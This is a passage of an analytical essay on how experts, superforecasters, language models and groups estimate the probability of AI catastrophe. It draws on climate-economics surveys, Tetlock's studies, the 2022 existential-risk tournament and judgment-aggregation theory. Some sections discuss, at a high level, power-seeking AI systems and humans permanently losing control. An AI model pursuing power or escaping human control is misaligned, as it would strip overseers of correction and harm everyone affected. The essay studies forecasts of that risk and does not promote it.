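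For *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), Nordhaus asked 19 experts from several disciplines how much output the world would lose in different warming scenarios. *Climate Change Policy* (Roughgarden and Schneider, 1999) reproduces the answers of the 18 who completed this part of the survey. The table shows the average of each group's central estimates.

| Group | 3 °C of warming by 2090 | 6 °C of warming by 2090 |
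|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Others, mostly conventional economists | 1.5% | 3.9% |

At 3 °C of warming, the natural scientists expected almost nine times as much economic damage as the conventional economists. But the groups were tiny. The natural scientists' averages exactly match those of two respondents, who answered 5% and 21% for 3 °C. The environmental economists' averages match those of three, who answered 1.5%, 1.9% and 16.3%, so two of them agreed with the conventional economists and one expected much more damage. The survey is good evidence that experts disagreed enormously, but weak evidence of what natural scientists in general believed.

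The damage function, which relates warming to lost economic output, depends on both natural science and economics, so neither natural scientists nor economists are experts on all of it. An economist who knows how farmers respond to a bad harvest may not know which crops will fail at 3 °C. A natural scientist may know which crops will fail but not whether farmers will plant something else, or how much a country loses when its farms shrink.

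The experts may also have been counting different things. Roughgarden and Schneider found that people who expected large losses tended to put a larger share of them outside the goods and services that national accounts measure. An ecologist and an economist could agree on how many species would die out and still give different percentages because they value a species differently, and more climate research wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

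The experts' disagreement had a large effect on the optimal carbon tax. Roughgarden and Schneider ran an early version of DICE many times with damage functions based on the experts' answers. In the original model, the optimal tax was about $5 per ton of carbon in 1995. The median of the new runs was $23, and 5% of them gave $193 or more.

In 2015 the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research group at New York University, surveyed a larger group of economists, all of whom had published on climate change in leading journals. These economists expected a loss of about 10% from 3 °C of warming by 2090, much closer to the natural scientists' 13% than to the conventional economists' 1.5%. The survey doesn't prove that the natural scientists were right, because the warming hasn't happened yet and economists who choose to study climate change may be unusually worried about it. But it gave anyone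 who had deferred to the conventional economists in 1994 as "the experts on output" a reason to reconsider.

### Pindyck's criticism

The economist Robert Pindyck thinks integrated assessment models are "close to useless" for choosing policies. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he argues that modellers can get almost any result they want by choosing the inputs.

His main example is the discount rate, which in a simple model is:

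Discount rate = pure preference for the present + (η × growth in consumption per person)

The number η measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable as people get richer. Nordhaus set η at 2 and the pure preference for the present at 1.5%, so with 2% growth his discount rate was 1.5% + (2 × 2%), or 5.5%. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government, thought it was wrong to value people less because they will be born later. He set the pure preference for the present at about zero and η at 1, which gives a discount rate of about 2%. Nordhaus's social cost of carbon was about $20 or less, and Stern's was over $200. They also disagreed about damages and the cost of cutting emissions, but much of the gap comes from a question of ethics. Pindyck says economists have little to offer on that question beyond their personal views.

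*The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015) is even harsher about the damage function, which it describes as "made up out of thin air". Nobody has observed what happens to the world economy after decades at 5 °C. Suppose two modellers agree that 3 °C would cost 3.1% of output, but one squares the temperature and the other cubes it. At 6 °C the first predicts a loss of about 12.5% and the second about 25%. No data can show which is right, and the gap is largest for catastrophic warming, which matters most.

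Some modellers try to deal with this by drawing the uncertain numbers at random thousands of times, as Froolow did for AI. Pindyck replies that the modellers have to make up the probability distributions too, and that even distributions with the same average and spread can give very different answers. He also worries that a complicated computer model makes an opinion look like science. In the 1970s, models predicting that the world would soon run out of resources impressed many people, although the models left out how rising prices lead people to use less and find substitutes.

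Defenders say that every model simplifies, and that experts who don't use an explicit model still rely on one in their heads, which nobody can inspect. Barrage and Nordhaus give some evidence for this defence. They compared recent estimates of the social cost of carbon from different models and found them surprisingly close once the discount rate was the same. A minister who sees estimates of $60 and $190 can therefore find out that much of the disagreement is about how to value the future, which climate physicists can't settle.

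That is a real benefit, but it supports using the models to find disagreements more than it supports trusting their totals.

Pindyck would rather ask many experts directly, perhaps with the help of a simple model. Howard and Sylvan (2016) propose, as a compromise, that modellers keep the equations but survey experts to set the most uncertain numbers. They point out that the official American estimates came from three models developed by only four economists.

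Those few modellers' choices may not represent their profession. The optimal policy in the 2023 version of DICE cuts emissions by 39% by 2050. But the Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) surveyed 738 economists, who widely agreed that the benefits of reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century would probably justify the costs. About a third of the economists invited responded, so they may not represent the profession either.

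### Replacing one part at a time

In 2017 the US National Academies recommended building future estimates of the social cost of carbon from separate modules for population and the economy, the climate, damages, and discounting. Specialists could then update each module as research in their field improved, without rebuilding the whole model. This makes it clearer who is responsible for each module. For example, epidemiologists can replace outdated estimates of deaths from heat, and everyone can see how much the overall estimate changes.

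Rennert and colleagues (2022) followed this advice in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*. Their model, GIVE, updates all four components. It gives an average cost of $185 per ton, with a range from $44 to $413. The official figure at the time was $51. Part of the increase comes from using a discount rate of 2% instead of the official 3%. In DICE the same change raises the cost from $87 to $176. The Environmental Protection Agency adopted a central figure of about $190 in 2023.

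Reusing a module can also spread its mistakes. In 2024 Maximilian Kotz and two colleagues published a paper in Nature that estimated how much warming would reduce incomes. Other economists then found faulty data for Uzbekistan. Excluding that country cut the projected loss by 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%. The team's own correction lowered the mid-century estimate only from 19% to 17%, but Nature retracted the paper in December 2025. By then a network of central banks had used the paper's damage estimates in scenarios for testing how well banks would cope with climate change, and the banks' risk managers could not reasonably have been expected to check Uzbekistan's economic records from the 1990s.

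Better modules don't guarantee that a government will use the result. In 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the group that produced the official estimates and told agencies to avoid putting a monetary value on emissions unless the law required it. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, the legal basis for limiting vehicle emissions.

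The agency expects the repeal of the vehicle standards to save Americans money, but Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that it will cost more than $700 billion over about 25 years. In November, Resources for the Future estimated that air pollution from repealing the vehicle and power-plant standards would do a further $780 billion of harm. An agency that leaves climate damage out of such a calculation in effect sets the social cost of carbon at zero, below even the $32 that DICE gives with a 5% discount rate.

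### Models of AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has built a similar model of how AI could change the economy. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) has three modules:

- **AI development:** investment in chips and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software.
- **Automation:** more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks people do now, and do them more cheaply.
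- **The economy:** automation raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in more AI.

As in DICE, the modules form a loop, so AI progress can pay for more AI progress. Users can change the assumptions and see what happens, for example by making some tasks much harder to automate or by letting investors be unsure how much computing power full automation requires.

Like DICE, GATE has a narrow link between its parts, because it has to count all software progress as an increase in effective compute. Epoch AI points out that this treats a technique that makes existing abilities cheaper the same as one that makes new abilities possible. An economist may find that simplification acceptable, but someone worried about AI catastrophe would want to know which kind of progress was happening.

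One of GATE's more important omissions is that its modules include no way for people to lose control of an AI system. No choice of settings can produce that outcome, so its absence from the model's runs provides no evidence about how likely it is.

GATE also has no competing companies or governments. An imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions for the benefit of everyone, so nobody releases a system early to beat a rival. Users can impose a tax on chips or a cap on the size of training runs, but the model doesn't predict whether a government would impose either one after an accident. GATE therefore helps assess Carlsmith's premise about timelines and, a little, the one about incentives, but not the other four.

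Mathematical convenience also influenced what the model includes. Epoch AI left out the possibility that AI speeds up research across the whole economy, partly because growth could then become so explosive that the planner's problem would be hard to solve. This is sensible for a first version, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it may make the growth forecasts too low. But it excludes one of the more extreme possibilities for a reason unrelated to its likelihood.

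The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which published a summary report in 2022, mapped how the disputed claims in arguments about AI catastrophe affect each other. These include claims about how suddenly AI might improve, whether training could give systems unintended goals, and whether safety research would arrive in time. Unlike GATE, the map includes loss of control, but it has much less on how governments would respond. It also doesn't give a probability of catastrophe until someone supplies numerical estimates.

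Combining GATE's timing with the map's account of the danger would require an equation connecting the two. GATE's output is the share of tasks that AI can do, while the danger depends on whether systems make long-term plans and understand how to gain power. AI could automate half of all office work without doing either. Economists and AI researchers would each have only part of the knowledge needed to write the equation.

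## Generalists and specialists compared by their records

No model covers every part of the question of AI catastrophe, so people have to fill the gaps with judgment. Specialists know more about each part, but generalists may be better at weighing the parts against each other. Researchers can test which matters more by asking both groups to forecast other questions and comparing their forecasts with what happens.

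### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts' predictions for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. By 2003 he had more than 82,000 predictions from 284 experts in politics, universities, business and journalism, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. The experts made predictions both inside and outside their own subjects.

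Collins describes Tetlock's method in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. A typical question had three possible answers, such as whether a government would lose strength, keep it or gain it at the next election. The expert divided ten points among the answers according to how likely each seemed. Tetlock then scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. Experts are well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and they discriminate well if they give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all between wet days and dry ones.

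The experts in Tetlock's study typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience. They did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but barely beat a rule that gave each of three possible answers an equal chance. Neither more experience nor forecasting in their own field made them more accurate. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that his main finding was how overconfident they were.

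The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this comparison is too harsh. Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only plausible answers, so even a random guess was plausible. Experts would easily have beaten chance if asked whether an economy would grow by a million per cent. They also had little at stake in the survey, and probably gave many answers without much thought.

Tetlock divided the experts by how they thought into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. When an outcome surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% as much as their own earlier answers implied they should, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. Both groups were experts, so the result favours the foxes' way of thinking but doesn't show that outsiders do better than specialists.

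Foxes and hedgehogs both made the mistake of forecasting as if their own view of the world were certainly right. Suppose a specialist is 70% sure of a theory that implies a 90% chance that a regime will reform, and would put the chance at 20% if the theory were wrong. Her forecast should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. Tetlock's experts tended to give the equivalent of 90%, which ignores the chance that the theory is wrong.

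Simple rules that predicted more of the same beat the experts, and more elaborate statistical models beat them by a wide margin. This is little help with AI catastrophe, because a rule that extended the past would give human extinction a probability of zero every year and would have a perfect record until extinction happened.

Foxes also lost their advantage when Tetlock split a question into scenarios. He asked some experts whether Quebec would leave Canada, then asked for the probability of many combinations of election results, referendum results and economic conditions. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 158%, and 209% for foxes. After the experts adjusted their answers to total 100%, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

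Carlsmith's reviewers had the opposite problem, since their overall estimates fell when they split the question into premises. The two results are compatible because the total comes out too high when people overestimate each of many separate scenarios and add them, and too low when they underestimate each of several necessary steps and multiply them. People who are good at weighing a question as a whole may therefore do worse when they have to answer it in parts.

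### How far superforecasters beat intelligence analysts

Tetlock's next project had more encouraging results for generalists. His team, the Good Judgment Project, entered a four-year forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Each year the team named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams together. The superforecasters' scores improved the next year, whereas they should have fallen back towards the average if the superforecasters had only been lucky.

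In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret material. People often cite this as proof that generalists beat specialists. The best available evidence is a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the agency's programme. In *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, Good Judgment executives Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say that the project's best methods were 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' prediction market on 139 questions. They add that nobody has data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts.

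Much of the difference may come from how the two sides combined their forecasts. The analysts used an internal market that had few trades. The Good Judgment method took forecasts from both superforecasters and ordinary volunteers, gave more weight to people with better records, and pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. For example, squaring the odds turns a pooled forecast of 70% into one of about 84%. This adjustment can help when each person knows only part of the evidence and so is too cautious.

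*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022) reviews the studies and finds that Good Judgment's volunteers did about as well as the analysts when both used markets. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. The next year, a market made up only of superforecasters roughly matched Good Judgment's best method. This suggests that the superforecasters might have beaten the analysts on equal terms, but the questions were different.

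It is also unclear whether the analysts were forecasting in their own fields. One reader of the review pointed out that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been predicting the price of the rouble.

Fairer comparisons show smaller differences. In the study that technicalities and Yagudin considered best, skilled forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. A crowd of forecasters outperformed a crowd of experts by about 3% in an unpublished extension of another study. The reviewers suspected that specialist knowledge might matter more in machine learning, though they were only 40% confident.

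### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, both groups estimated the probability of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on various risks. They made forecasts in four stages, working in teams, writing out their reasons and revising their forecasts after seeing other people's.

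Hadshar and the institute report the medians for AI. In the tournament, "catastrophe" meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant that it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. A permanent loss of human control that killed nobody counted as neither.

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
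| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Few people changed their minds during the tournament, although the institute offered money for persuading others. Participants who discussed it afterwards partly blamed the format. One reported forgetting their own reasoning by the time teammates gave feedback, which often took more than a week. But the institute's later adversarial collaboration included video calls and hardly changed anyone's mind either, so the format probably wasn't the main obstacle.

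Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. With that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, which reduced the ratio between them from about nine to six.

Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Knowing about neural networks can't explain a high estimate for nuclear war, so some of the disagreement probably comes from a general attitude to danger.

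The experts weren't a typical sample of their fields. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months on a tournament about the end of the world may be more worried about it than their colleagues.

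The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on questions about years after 2030 it rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Superforecasters were better at this, and in both groups the people who did it best gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median estimate of 3% for catastrophe by 2100.

The superforecasters' advantage in predicting people's opinions would be a reason to prefer their lower numbers if people who are good at that were also good at predicting events decades away, but nobody knows whether they are. The advantage also came entirely from predicting the opinions of other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

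Tiny probabilities are also hard to measure. When the institute asked members of the public for the probability of extinction, their answers were about a million times lower if the question used odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An institute employee expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, but even a much weaker one could matter for a figure such as 0.38%.

Although the two groups estimated different probabilities, both would have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks.

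### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse and would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants.

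As in Tetlock's first study, individual forecasters didn't beat the rule of predicting no change or the rule of extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

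Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
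| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of the four results favours the experts by a factor of between two and four. If the results were independent, someone who had trusted both groups equally on AI progress should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1. The evidence is much weaker than that because all four results had much the same cause: language models improved faster than expected.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, but the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

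The experts expected faster technological change in both areas, but this made their forecasts more accurate only in AI. The AI experts may have understood their subject better, or experts may tend to expect more from the technologies they study. Four results about AI aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Why a good record doesn't give authority on catastrophe

The participants who were most accurate on short-run questions did not agree about long-run risks. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Agreement among the most accurate participants would have given other people some reason to adopt their estimates.

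Suppose the most accurate quarter of participants has 40 people, half of whom put the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.5% and half at 15%. The least accurate quarter is split in the same way. Someone who trusts only the most accurate participants still has to choose between 0.5% and 15%, and the participants' records don't help with that choice, even if their accuracy would carry over fully to events in 2100.

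Nobody has shown that skill at short-range forecasting extends to existential risk. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback is slow and short-range proxies for long-range questions are hard to find.

The lack of correlation doesn't prove that no link exists. With only 38 questions, luck affects everyone's score, and a modest link could easily have gone unnoticed. Questions about rare events also favored people who expect little to change, while those about AI favored people who expect a lot, and these effects may have offset each other.

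More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The results will show whether people who forecast well over eight years have different views about catastrophe from everyone else.

Until then, superforecasters' reputation for short-range accuracy adds little credibility to their low estimates of AI catastrophe, including the 1% they gave Carlsmith's argument. This record doesn't give experts authority either, since their better results on AI progress are relevant to the premise about timelines but much less to the one about disempowerment.

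### The expert panel in 2026

Since the summer of 2025, the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers the late 2025 survey, found that experts and superforecasters mostly expected similar progress. Where they differed, experts tended to expect more.

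The experts were still too cautious. Their median forecast was that the best AI system would solve 33% of the problems in a hard programming test by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of those problems soon after the survey closed.

In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from the first survey about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity, 9 to agriculture and 10 to the rise of humans. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap roughly halved in about nine months. Months of argument in 2022 had changed few minds, so new evidence about AI may have been more persuasive than argument. But people who agree that AI will matter as much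 as electricity can still disagree about whether it will cause a catastrophe.

The next survey, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked experts how likely AI is to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

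The tournament's AI experts had given almost the same event a 12% probability without assuming rapid progress. The panel's overall figure would presumably be between 2% and 10%, so the expert estimate seems to depend considerably on which experts are chosen.

Superforecasters rated smaller AI disasters slightly more likely than experts did. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the experts gave 62%. The low extinction estimates the superforecasters gave in 2022 therefore reflect doubt that the damage would become so extreme, not a belief that AI is harmless.

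### AI systems as generalists

AI systems are obvious candidates for generalists because they have read about more subjects than any person. They have also caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test, which draws questions from prediction markets and from data series such as share prices.

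This was earlier than people had expected. In a survey published that February, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The systems had matched the score without clearly beating it, but the superforecasters' guess already looked more accurate than the experts'.

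Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts were made in 2024 by superforecasters working mostly alone, without the discussion and updating they normally rely on. The institute has to estimate statistically how these forecasters would have done on newer questions.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids this problem by giving people and AI systems the same new questions. In the second quarter of 2025, its team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI forecasters by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that by summer 2026 the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, which is not statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

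Some AI forecasts may rely more on other people's judgment than on the system's own. For market questions, ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price, and forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten the prices they saw, and neither had the superforecasters' median. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast an election, but it wouldn't work for human extinction. Traders have no reason to make that price accurate, because nobody could collect the winnings.

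Splitting up the question of AI catastrophe also requires conditional forecasts, since most of Carlsmith's premises are conditional. When the institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says the researchers he spoke to expect gradual improvement but think AI is still worse at conditional forecasting than top superforecasters.

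AI progress has been difficult for everyone to predict. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, but AI solved one within months.

In an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. He decided the question was too unusual for their record to count for much, then admitted he was rejecting their advice the first time it really challenged him.

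### 241 language models and one number

The probability of existential catastrophe from AI is even more unusual. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers to estimate it (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). He used the wording of a survey of AI researchers, which asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The models answered without searching the web.

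| | 1,321 AI researchers | 241 language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The models' estimates varied far less than the researchers' did. The spread was smaller among newer models than among older ones, and longer reasoning hardly changed a model's estimate. Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers.

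Agreement among the language models is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who had each studied the question separately, because the models learn from much of the same text. Kauk thinks their answers probably aren't independent judgments. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and their training text probably included the results of the survey that the question came from.

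Shared errors reduce how much a large number of estimates is worth. If *n* estimates have errors with a correlation of *r*, averaging them removes as much random error as averaging this many independent estimates:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation were 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 241 models would count as about 1.25 independent ones, and adding another thousand would make almost no difference.

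Agreement among chatbots is evidence about the risk only if their answers would have been different had the risk been different. If they would answer 10% whether the true probability was 1% or 30%, that answer gives no reason to prefer either figure. Their agreement is better evidence of what people have written about AI and of how companies train their models. Experts don't agree on about 10%, but someone who consulted ten chatbots could easily conclude that they do.

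More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical answer rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. This pattern is harder to explain as repetition of human opinions. The higher estimates might reflect a more accurate picture of what AI can do, or the models might only have learned from a different selection of human opinions. The forecasting record can't settle this, because the systems that match top human forecasters usually search for current information and combine several forecasts, while Kauk's models answered a single prompt from their training.

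Kauk suggests removing published estimates from a model's training data and asking again. If its answer changed from 10% to 1% or 40%, the original figure would mostly have come from those estimates. If the answer stayed at 10%, the model could still have learned it from people's arguments about AI, so the result wouldn't show that the model had assessed the risk independently.

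## Groups that know what no member knows

Nobody has a forecasting record that makes them an expert on the probability of AI catastrophe, but a group might be an expert even if none of its members is. Its members can each estimate the total probability and take the median or average, which cancels out some of the random errors in estimates they could have made alone. They can also divide the question so that each member answers the part they know best and someone combines the answers, which could give the group knowledge that no member has.

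### Physicists and navigators

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a physics paper with 99 authors. Their team examined more than two million pictures to find and measure 47 events involving short-lived "charmed" particles. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. None could have revised the theory if the result had required it, and most theorists couldn't have run the experiment.

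Hardwig simplifies this kind of work into a chain of five people. A and B each know one fact from their own evidence. C trusts A and knows what follows from A's fact. D trusts B and C, and knows that their two results together imply a conclusion. E simply trusts D. Hardwig thinks either D and E know the conclusion without having the evidence for it, or only the five together know it. If expertise requires having the evidence and skills, the group is the expert here.

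C and D matter as much as A and B, because they know how the facts fit together. A group studying AI catastrophe may have nobody like them. Its engineers may know how a power-seeking system would behave, and its historians may know how governments handled past disasters, but perhaps nobody knows how governments would handle such a system. Hardwig also points out that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. If the question is whether humanity could recover from a trillion-dollar AI disaster, the last person in the chain may only be guessing.

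The physicists could also expect others to improve on their work. One of them thought another team would have a much better measurement within three years.

Navigation teams on large ships find their mistakes much sooner. For *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins observed teams working out the positions of naval vessels. Some members read off the directions of landmarks, and a plotter turns each reading into a line on the chart. Two lines are enough to give a position, but the plotter always draws a third. If all three readings are good, the lines form a small triangle, and a bad reading makes the triangle larger. The teams made surprisingly many errors but caught and corrected nearly all of them.

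The way ships' navigation teams were organised helped them catch errors. Navigators start by taking readings and later move on to plotting, so the plotter knows from experience how readings go wrong. Some ships also have an evaluator, whose only job is to watch for errors. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, argues that what a group can work out depends on its organisation, and that nobody could predict it from knowing the members alone.

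A panel on AI catastrophe could easily appoint an evaluator who gives no probabilities and only checks whether the specialists' answers fit together. It would be harder to find specialists who have done one another's jobs, as the navigators had, since few historians have trained a neural network. The panel also has nothing like the navigators' third landmark to check its overall probability against. The closest substitute is to calculate that probability in two different ways and compare the results.

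### A majority for each premise but not for the conclusion

The two results can differ even if every member's opinions are consistent. In *Group knowledge and group rationality*, List imagines three experts who have to report on a city's air pollution and decide each claim by majority vote.

| | Pollution is above a certain level | If it is, residents have a much higher risk of lung disease | Residents have a much higher risk of lung disease |
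|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, a majority of a group accepts each of two premises, but a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, explains that the philosopher Philip Pettit developed the idea from a puzzle about courts, where the verdict can depend on whether the judges vote on each legal issue or on the verdict itself. Pettit saw that the same thing could happen in any group, including a committee of experts.

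A cleverer voting rule wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a rule has to work for whatever consistent opinions the members hold, give everyone equal weight, and decide every claim in the same way, using only the votes on that claim. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no such rule can always give the group a complete and consistent set of answers, a result they discuss in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004).

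The group therefore has to give something up. If the pollution experts vote on the premises and work out the conclusion from them, they will report that residents are in danger, but if they vote only on the conclusion, they will report that residents are not in danger.

They could also let one specialist decide each premise. If expert 1 decides the pollution level and expert 2 decides its effect on health, the answer is no. If expert 3 replaces expert 2, the answer is yes. Whoever appoints the specialists can therefore determine the result without changing anyone's mind.

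### The same problem with probabilities

Probabilities don't remove the dilemma. In this invented example, three experts consider a two-step argument about AI:

| | Companies use a power-seeking system | If they do, people permanently lose control | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Expert 2 | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Expert 3 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Median | 90% | 90% | 18% |

Multiplying the medians for the two steps gives 81%, but the median of the experts' totals is 18%. Experts 2 and 3 each have a serious doubt, but about different steps, so neither doubt affects the medians for the steps.

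Something similar happened with Carlsmith's reviewers. Nine of them gave a probability for each of the six premises and an overall estimate. Their median probabilities for the premises were 65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%, which multiply to about 9.6%. Their median overall estimate was 3.5%, and only three of the nine gave one above 9.6%. Thorstad mainly doubted the premises about alignment difficulty and disempowerment, while the software engineer mainly doubted the one about high-impact failures.

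For the superforecasters, the difference went the other way. Their premise medians multiply to 0.2%, but their overall median was 1%. This can happen if most people doubt each step but few doubt all of them. If one of the three experts had answered 90% and 20%, another 20% and 90%, and the third 20% for both, the medians for the steps would multiply to 4%, but the median total would be 18%. The superforecasters may also have given the whole argument a higher probability than their own premises implied, as Garfinkel would have done.

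The choice between medians and averages matters as well. The table shows four ways of combining the same nine reviewers' answers.

| | Combine each premise, then multiply | Combine the overall estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 9.6% | 3.5% |
| Average | 5.6% | 13.6% |

With averages, the overall estimates give the higher figure. Kokotajlo's 65% accounts for more than half of the 13.6%. If a group announced any of these four numbers as its view, that number would reflect its choice of method as well as its members' opinions.

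### Which to combine first

List shows when voting on the premises is more accurate than voting on the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion is true only if two premises are both true, and each member has an independent 54% chance of being right about each premise. A single member gets both right 29% of the time. A group of 101 that votes on each premise separately gets both right about 62% of the time, and larger groups do better.

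If the group votes on the conclusion instead, it will usually reject a true conclusion, because each member recognises it only 29% of the time. With six premises, as in Carlsmith's argument, members would have to be right about each premise more than 89% of the time for a large group to reliably recognise a true conclusion this way. Voting on the conclusion rarely produces false alarms, but for AI catastrophe a missed danger would probably be worse than a false alarm.

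Dividing a question among specialists can improve the result further, even when specialising makes people only slightly more accurate. Suppose 50 people are each right 60% of the time about two premises. In List's model, if they split into two groups of 25 and each group studies one premise, the specialists need to be right only about 64% of the time to outperform the full group.

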